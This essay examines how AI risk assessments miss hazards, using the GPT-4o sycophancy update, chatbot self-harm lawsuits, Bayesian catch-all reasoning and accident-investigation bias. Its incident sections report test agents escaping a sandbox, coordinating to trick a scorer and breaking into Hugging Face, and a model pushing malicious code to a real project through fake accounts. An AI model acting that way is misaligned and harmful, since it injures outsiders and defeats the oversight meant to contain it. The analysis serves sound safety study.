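The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It lists the same four risks as OpenAI's governance framework: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

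The named risks had a visible effect, since manipulation returned to one of OpenAI's lists in a document the company wrote partly to comply with the code. The open search has had less visible effect. OpenAI's framework contains only the four named risks. The company may have searched properly and found nothing else that qualified, but one would also expect this result if people treated the examples as the whole list.

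The AI Act defines scope in more traditional terms for AI *systems* than for the general models inside them. The *intended purpose* is the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. If the homework company's terms limit accounts to adults but its advertisement shows a ten-year-old, the advertisement also counts. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Unlike the draft of ISO/IEC 42005, this definition is not tied to the behaviour of "intended users", so it would cover a child who borrows a parent's account.

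The definition helps the child only if the product is subject to a duty to assess risk. The Act's main risk-assessment duties cover high-risk systems, which may not include a homework helper. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months.

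A legal duty to consider misuse also doesn't give a company a method for finding it. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for frontier models, whose abilities change with the prompts and tools people give them. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

### Safety cases for AI

A safety case, the kind of document that failed to protect the Nimrod, starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. For Astra, the main claim might be that the safeguards reduce the risk of severe cyber harm to an acceptable level. The refusal tests would be evidence for the smaller claim that malicious users cannot get dangerous help, and the cheating tests would be evidence that the model does not attack anything on its own.

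OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

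Critics object that a safety case starts from a conclusion that its writers must then support. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, has warned that this encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. The Nimrod team worked this way. A team writing the case for Astra could likewise report only that the model made no attempts to cheat. But a clean result in 200 tests would still be compatible with an attempt in about 1.5% of cases, and a model that recognised the tests might behave differently elsewhere.

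Defenders of written safety arguments reply that people who believe a product is safe will think so with or without a document, and that writing out the argument lets others criticise it. A reviewer can challenge a written claim that a model did not recognise a test, but not an engineer's general confidence. OpenAI's governance framework partly supports such criticism by requiring the company to record why it considers a risk acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

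The reply holds for assumptions that appear in the argument, if someone has the time and independence to challenge them. The Nimrod safety case missed the fire risk even though there was an independent adviser. A safety case also exposes only what its main claim covers. A reviewer could check every step of the argument about cyberattacks without finding a reason to ask about persuasion. If the main claim were "this model is safe to release to the public", the reviewer would at least have a reason to ask.

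### Review before release

A decision about release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training or while employees are using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

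During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The company regards the move to internal use as a large change in risk, because employees start to use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's chat system and source code. Before the move, the model has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it. External deployment adds further evaluations and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders.

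The 2025 framework had already extended beyond public releases to some agents that only employees would use. It also required safeguards during development, but only for models that reached the highest threshold, Critical, in one of three categories. Under the new procedure, every frontier model goes through the reviews when it reaches a given stage, even if nobody has yet recognised what it can do.

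Monitoring has widened in the same way. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools. It now monitors all research and internal use of frontier models. According to its August announcement, the automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that gradually talked an employee into a bad decision would fit none of those descriptions.

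## Harms that tests of language models did not look for

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

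### The tests that the GPT-4o update passed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly requests from malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No obstacle to release |
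| Trial with a small number of real users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, so they did not look for flattery given to someone who asks for an honest opinion. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mostly to track its progress rather than to decide on releases.

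OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, though their work had not become part of the release process.

The trial with real users was a poor substitute for such a test because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update's training had also used as a new reward. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

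Suppose the homework company gives 1,000 conversations to its old chatbot and 1,000 similar ones to a friendlier version. In 980 of each, students ask about homework, and each version gets 490 thumbs-up. In the other 20, a student proposes something harmful, such as skipping meals before an exam. The old version objects and gets 5 thumbs-up, while the new one agrees and gets 15. The total rises from 495 to 505 entirely because of the harmful answers.

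OpenAI's hands-on testers came closer to finding the problem, but they were more concerned about the model's tone and style and did not name sycophancy. The ratings were good, so the company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

### Unlisted, unmeasured or outweighed

An assessment can miss a harm in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

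| The hazard was | What happened before the harm | Example from the homework chatbot | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | Nobody included it in the assessment | The team never thinks of children | A wider search for hazards |
| Listed but not measured | The team knew about it, but had no test that could show how bad it was | The list mentions children, but all the test prompts come from adults | A new test |
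| Measured but outweighed | People saw evidence of it and gave something else more weight | Tests show bad advice to children, and managers release the chatbot anyway in time for the school year | A different rule for decisions, or different people to make them |

A case is purely a scoping failure only if the first analysis did not list the hazard. In the other cases, the analysis included the hazard and something went wrong later. The best evidence for telling these cases apart is what people wrote before the harm, because hindsight bias can distort later accounts. In a large organisation, one department can also list a hazard that is missing from the assessment another department uses.

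Sycophancy in GPT-4o was listed but not measured. A sycophancy test would have shown managers what was behind the testers' vague unease, which they were weighing against clear numbers. This holds even if one counts the testers' impressions as a measurement that the users' ratings outweighed. The scope also had a smaller omission. OpenAI admits that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, although this use had grown over the previous year. Flattery does much more damage in such advice than in help with a spreadsheet.

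OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full release, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and started the rollback on Monday. It then promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to treat personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to stop a release, even without exact measurements. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try new versions early. These changes address both the missing test and the way the company had weighed its evidence.

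The quick correction supports the view that later work repairs a poor start, at least when millions of people can notice a change at once. A chatbot's effect on one lonely person over several months is much harder to see.

### Emotional dependence and self-harm

A lawsuit filed in August 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, discussed the suit and other reported harms to children with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

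OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, published months before the lawsuit, mentions tests of how its models answered questions about suicide. Emotional reliance was still only a research subject at that point. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August. It had some measure by then, because it reported that the rate of poor responses in mental health emergencies was more than 25% lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o.

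In the same post, the company listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short. Tests of single answers can easily miss this problem. Suppose a chatbot responds properly to 99% of messages from people in distress. If one person sends 100 such messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad response is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The risk is higher if the safeguards weaken during the conversation.

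#### How many people were affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often such conversations happen. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

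Even with the 500 million weekly users of that spring, 0.15% is 750,000 people showing signs of suicidal planning in a week. A trial with 10,000 users would include only about 15 such people. If an update made the model's answers worse for a third of them, the company would have to find five people among 10,000, and some of those five might have given the bad answers a thumbs-up.

The estimates count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

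#### What OpenAI added to its tests

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that it released on 3 October. It estimated that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI also published scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5 (higher is better).

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
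| Mental health (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |

The August version did far better on intent to self-harm than on the two subjects with new tests. We would expect this if developers mostly improve what they measure, although the new tests may also have been harder. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. The October scores may also overstate the model's performance, since the company built the tests and trained the model during the same effort.

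Heise's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI will include these subjects in its safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had also announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to the company's slower reasoning models. Later work tries to recognise danger that becomes clear only over many messages, which OpenAI calls a difficult, long-term challenge because the signs can be subtle and hidden in ordinary conversation.

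#### Lawsuits and rules

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted many more such suits, partly because the law firm representing Kentucky had helped lead litigation over opioids and social media. In June, Florida filed what its attorney general called the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

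States are also making rules. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they refer users to crisis services, so a company that had listed suicide as a hazard without counting anything would have to count at least those referrals.

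The published evidence indicates that emotional dependence was listed but not measured. Suicide was listed and partly measured, but the measurements did not adequately cover long conversations. The lawsuits could change this assessment. Florida alleges in a press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. If a court finds that it did, at least some of the harm occurred because OpenAI had evidence of the risk but gave other considerations more weight, though the allegation alone is not enough to establish this.

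### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a safety test itself caused harm. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult tasks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models worked as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and each was supposed to stay inside a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. Instead, agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

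According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also compromised another outside service and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

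METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board (METR, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program.

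The design of the test contributed to this. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, in many cases because they misunderstood the scoring, and their attack did not improve their scores.

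#### What OpenAI had assumed

The test depended on isolation. OpenAI had checked the sandbox and believed it would hold, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

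Escape was still a listed hazard, since the technical report lists uncontrolled network activity among the risks the sandbox was meant to prevent. That passage does not mention cooperation between agents from separate tests, so this part of the danger may not have been listed.

OpenAI also had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
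- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using a message board and reaching other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again.

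OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the record as a failure both to notice and to act on warning signs.

The hazard fits "measured but outweighed" best. The missing monitors were a failure of measurement, but the June alert gave staff enough information to stop the test, and they decided against it. It is also possible that they weighed the wrong things. A company should pause a test when

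p > C / H

where p is the chance of an escape, C the cost of pausing and H the harm from an escape. Suppose a pause costs 1 unit, and an escape would cost the company 10 units and outsiders 90. Counting everyone, the company should pause if the chance of an escape is above 1%. If it leaves out the outsiders, it will continue until the chance reaches 10%. An omission in the list of affected people can therefore make a company outweigh a hazard that it has listed and measured.

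This classification relies largely on OpenAI's own account. Greenblatt notes that the independent investigation covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. It did not cover the earlier warnings either. But OpenAI's account of those warnings is credible, because the company had little to gain from falsely claiming that it had missed them.

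#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from these practices.

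OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that the company informed Hugging Face the next day.

A court could find the attack foreseeable without deciding which of the three failures occurred, because a company can be at fault either for ignoring a hazard on its own list or for overlooking one that any careful company would have listed. Bonta mostly argues that OpenAI ignored a hazard it had already identified, citing the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. If he is right, the incident was even less of a scoping failure than OpenAI's account suggests.

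### The British test that reached a real software project

One week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. The institute had been asking models to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

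In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted but treats the incident as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the problem in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). If those 43 runs are among AISI's 122, other models had one such run in the remaining 79.

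OpenAI had relied on a sandbox to keep its agents off the internet, but AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what malicious users could do with them. Because the agents could reach the internet, AISI relied on them to attack only the simulated network. Yet it had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the technical report.

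Of these cases, this one comes closest to a pure scoping failure. AISI was looking for harm that a model might do later, with a malicious user, and appears to have given little thought to who could be hurt during the test. If it had listed the maintainers of outside software among the people affected, it would probably have restricted the agents' access or at least given them rules. Planning documents could still show that AISI considered the danger and decided it was outweighed, which would not be a scoping failure.

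Anthropic knew more about its model than this test reflected. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident partly to motivated reasoning and partly to the model's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in earlier system cards. AISI, however, had apparently not listed the people this behaviour could affect.

Clear rules might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. AISI has since improved its sandboxes and monitoring,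 and internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

#### Four tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic found another version of the problem in its own records. In four cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, Claude models had gained access to real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. The hazard seems to have been listed, since the testers intended to keep the models offline, but not measured, since nobody noticed that they were online.

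Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched for these incidents in about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search found three incidents but missed a set of tests that also turned out to be online. Those tests contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Claude is from the same family as the models under investigation, so the result would be more convincing if someone had also checked a random sample by hand.

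## Why later evidence may fail to correct the first analysis

Anthropic's first search missed an incident because it covered only the tests that the company believed could have been online. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs, has a similar limit, because evidence can shift probability only among the explanations being considered.

### A possibility with no probability

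The rule gives the probability of an explanation H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of H before the evidence arrived. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if H were true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. If the prior is zero, the result is zero whatever the evidence.

Suppose the homework company wants to know what is causing a series of worrying complaints. The team considers factual errors, with a prior of .6, and misuse by people trying to provoke the chatbot, with a prior of .4. It overlooks emotional dependence, where a user comes to rely on the chatbot as a friend. The next complaint is about a user in distress.

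| Explanation | Prior | Probability that a complaint reports distress | After one such report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | .6 | .10 | 88% |
| Misuse | .4 | .02 | 12% |
| Emotional dependence | Not listed (0) | .60 | 0% |

Factual errors get .6 × .10 = .06 and misuse gets .4 × .02 = .008, so factual errors account for .06 of the .068 total, or 88%. The report was six times as probable under the missing explanation as under factual errors, yet the team became more confident in factual errors after seeing it. Two more such reports would raise that confidence to 99.5%.

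The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against priors of exactly zero or one for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this *Cromwell's rule*. If the team follows it by reserving 1% for emotional dependence and scaling the other two down to .594 and .396, the same reports have a different effect:

| Independent reports of distress | Factual errors | Misuse | Emotional dependence |
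|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| 2 | 61% | 2% | 37% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.1% | 78% |

The first report still raises the probability of the wrong explanation from 59% to 81%. A team that reviewed its analysis only once, after that report, would think experience had confirmed it.

The exact size of the reserve matters less than one might expect. With a prior of one in a million, emotional dependence would overtake factual errors after eight reports instead of three. But the calculation assumes that the reports are independent, and three relatives' complaints about the same conversation provide little more evidence than one.

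### The trouble with "something else"

The team could reserve the 1% only because the example named the missing explanation and stated how often it leads to distress. A real team would have to reserve it for "something else", and nobody knows how often that leads to distress.

In a discussion published in 1962, part of which *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints, the statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that it never is. Leonard Savage, also a statistician, replied that one can always complete the list with a catch-all, "something else". He admitted that the likelihood of the data under the catch-all would be "particularly vague", but thought its prior was usually very small. Barnard asked how probable heads would be on a penny toss, given "something else".

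Lindley, who also took part, saw no difficulty. He held that a probability is conditional on nothing new turning up, and that if somebody has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, "we bring it in". Barnard answered that this makes such figures hard to compare, because two studies may have left out different things. Another participant, E.S. Pearson, suggested that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional but forget it by the time they reach the answer. This is a common problem with risk reports, where "88% likely to be factual errors, if it is either factual errors or misuse" easily becomes "88% likely to be factual errors" in a summary for managers.

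This vagueness matters because an explanation that looks negligible can change the whole result. An analyst might assign 1% to "something else" and then receive three reports of distress. The probability of "something else" rises to 94% if the unknown explanation makes distress certain, but falls to about 0.01% if it makes distress as rare as misuse does. Both answers follow correctly from the same prior and the same reports. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses the broader problem of when it is safe to leave implausible alternatives out of a calculation.

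#### Checking the fit separately

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the catch-all a positive but unspecified prior and an unspecified likelihood. The team can no longer say how probable factual errors are, but it can still compare their probability with that of misuse, because the unknown quantities cancel out of the ratio.

Their main example is a food inspector who secretly tests five dishes at a restaurant. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which has a 1 in 10 billion chance of happening in the careful kitchen and about a 1 in 3,000 chance in the careless one, so the careless kitchen becomes more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But five positives out of five would be surprising in either kitchen. The inspector begins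 to suspect her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

If she now gives the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated a prior of just 1%, her five results raise its probability to 98%. She should be a little careful with that figure, because she invented the hypothesis to fit the results, and people can do that for almost any set of results. She could easily settle the matter by using a test strip on a clean plate.

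The homework company could have noticed its problem in the same way. Under its two listed explanations, three reports of distress in a row had a probability of about 1 in 1,700. Its formula would still give factual errors a probability of 99.5%, because it only compares the listed explanations with each other. The team has to check separately whether any of them fits the reports well.

The team should choose the sample before looking, because if it searches thousands of complaints, it will find three reports of distress in a row somewhere. Suppose it decides to read the next 100 complaints. If the better of the listed explanations were true, about ten would report distress, and the chance of 25 or more would be less than 1 in 70,000. With a check like this, the team can learn that something is missing from the list, but not what. Wenmackers and Romeijn likewise leave the decision to introduce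 a new hypothesis outside their model.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that even very able people often fail to think of the right explanation. Scientists frequently support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford used the history of biology to show that it often wasn't. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the child. He apparently did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford calls such theories *unconceived alternatives* and infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

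Critics reply that science now has far more people, money and competition than in Darwin's time, so it may miss fewer alternatives. The argument about missed alternatives is also strongest for fundamental theories about things nobody can observe, and the hazards of a homework chatbot are much more ordinary. A teacher or child psychologist could have suggested emotional dependence within minutes. Many hazards are missed because the people who could think of them are not on the team.

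Stanford's argument applies more directly to an AI system with abilities that no earlier product had. Specialists assessing such a system may all miss the same danger, and ruling out every danger they can name provides little evidence about any others.

### What a new possibility does to the old numbers

When somebody finally suggests emotional dependence, the team starts to consider a possibility it had not considered before, which philosophers call *awareness growth*. The team can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs when it learns that a listed possibility is true, but the rule includes no procedure for adding a possibility to the list.

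Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that adding a new possibility should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. The homework example followed this rule. The probability of factual errors fell from .6 to .594 and that of misuse from .4 to .396, which kept their ratio at 3 to 2.

According to a summary from Stockholm University, Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) concludes that this conservative rule does not hold in general and defends a more restricted one. A variation on the homework example shows how the rule can fail. Suppose the team had put misuse at .4 largely because of long, strange late-night conversations. Emotional dependence would explain many of those conversations too, so the team should take probability mainly from misuse and might end up with .6 for factual errors, .2 for misuse and .2 for dependence.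 A single report of distress would then raise dependence to 65%, compared with 8% in the earlier calculation. If the team kept the old ratio out of habit, it would preserve part of its original mistake.

Other proposals allow larger changes. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out possibilities that a person had taken seriously. Schipper (2025) shows that someone slightly less than fully confident in their old probabilities may abandon them altogether when they become aware of something new. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two stages that are easy to confuse. In the homework example, the team would first decide what "misuse" means now that "emotional dependence" has been added, and only then assign probabilities.

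de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the traditional approach against all of these. Many philosophers reject it because it needs a catch-all, and they see no principled way to give a catch-all a probability. De Canson argues that this is no reason to reject catch-alls, and that awareness growth is an improvement in a person's ability to tell possibilities apart. On this view, emotional dependence was always somewhere in the space of possibilities, and the team has learned to distinguish it from its surroundings.

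Safety teams have to choose a rule even if they don't settle this debate. Keeping the old ratios is easiest, and it is reasonable when the new hazard is unrelated to the evidence behind the old numbers. If the hazard is related to that evidence, the team needs to reread it, including complaints it closed long ago. Karni and Vierø (2016) also model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine and choose accordingly. A company with that expectation might keep the full text of its complaints even though only a count is needed for its current categories.

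### Belief perseverance and selective testing

People sometimes keep a belief after learning that its basis was false, an effect called *belief perseverance*. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and gave them made-up scores. The experimenters then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance. People who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than people who had received low ones. One explanation is that people had meanwhile found their own reasons for the score ("I've always been good at reading people"), and still believed those reasons after learning the score was fake.

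People may also avoid the tests that could prove them wrong. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most proposed sets that fitted their own guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was that the numbers had to increase, so every such set got a "yes". Only six students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Testing cases that fit one's theory is often efficient, especially when the theory predicts something rare. It fails when the theory is too narrow, as when a team tests a chatbot only with adults but children use it too.

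#### An experiment with accident investigators

MacLean (2010), in *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, tested whether a first impression survives later evidence in an accident investigation. The participants were 153 undergraduates and, in a separate study, 39 professional investigators. Each participant read about the unsafe history of either a tire or a worker who handled tires, and practised by explaining how that tire or worker could have caused an accident. They then read about another accident, designed so that the worker and the tire were equally to blame, and divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tire and other factors. After reading one more piece of evidence against the worker and one against the tire, they divided the cause again.

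The undergraduates' first answers followed the history they had read:

| Unsafe history given for | Cause assigned to the worker | Cause assigned to the tire |
|---|---|---|
| The worker | 58% | 32% |
| The tire | 43% | 48% |

The professionals' first answers also depended on which history they had read. This effect accounted for about 17% of the variation that other effects in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.17). That is large by the usual standards in psychology, though the group was small.

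After the professionals received the extra evidence, their answers no longer differed significantly between the two histories, which suggests that the evidence partly corrected the first impression. But they still had a general tendency to blame the person, which they may have had before the experiment. They assigned 51% of the cause to the worker and 28% to the tire.

MacLean also found that people rated both new pieces of evidence as slightly supporting their original view, although the two pointed in different directions. On a nine-point scale with 5 as neutral, the professionals' averages were 6.10 and 6.15. MacLean attributes this to biased interpretation. But the ratings may not reflect bias, because most people had blamed both the worker and the tire, and evidence against either one supports part of that view. The design also assumed that a worker's unsafe record should count for nothing,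 which is debatable.

In the first round, undergraduates asked for about as much information on the worker as on the tire, whichever history they had read. This gives little support to the idea that people look only for evidence that fits what they already think.

Professionals who had taken a short lesson on "tunnel vision" assigned 33% of the cause to other factors, compared with 19% for those who had not. Unlike the others, they did not blame the worker significantly more than the tire. Yet they did not list significantly more possible causes. The lesson made people more cautious about the explanations they were given, which is useful, but if an analysis omits a hazard, someone still has to add it. Only 16 of the professionals received the lesson, so even the favourable result needs repeating.

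### Premature closure in medicine

In medicine, *premature closure* is the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. In a 2005 study of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, Graber, Franklin and Gordon found that premature closure was the most common single cause. Lack of medical knowledge was rarely a cause. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the cases and organisational problems, such as poor communication, to 65%, so many errors involved both.

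Like accident reports, the study covered only failures, so it cannot show how often stopping early leads to a wrong diagnosis. Doctors who stop early are often right, and considering twenty diseases for every sore throat would not help patients.

Premature closure is hard to notice because the first answer is often partly true. For example, a member of a chatbot's support staff reads a complaint about a distressed user and finds a wrong calorie figure in the conversation. The company corrects the figure and closes the complaint as a factual error. The correction was right, but the user had also talked to the chatbot for five hours a day, and the staff member had no reason to keep reading after finding an error that fitted the form.

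### How manuals shape the causes investigators find

Organisations turn such habits into procedures. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Each contained an *accident model*, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used complex linear models, in which several chains of cause and effect combine to produce the accident. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information.

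Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the causes investigators find reflect the accident model they start with. They also describe a pattern they call "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix", in which the organisation usually treats those causes as specific problems to fix. If the model omits a kind of cause, investigators can therefore miss it and the organisation can leave it unfixed. For example, when a hazard arises from interactions between parts that each work as designed, an investigator looking for a chain of failures may name the nearest deviation from a rule as the cause.

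Evidence from real investigations suggests that many investigators do no better than their manuals require. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (2011) analysed two years of railway accident reports from three Scandinavian countries. The reports concentrated on equipment, physical processes and the actions of the people directly involved, and paid much less attention to organisations and regulators. Interviews showed that investigators tended to emphasise factors from their own area of expertise. The study does not establish what the right balance would have been, since some railway accidents are caused by a broken part. But if the choice of investigator predicts the kind of cause reported, the evidence from the accident is not the only influence on the finding.

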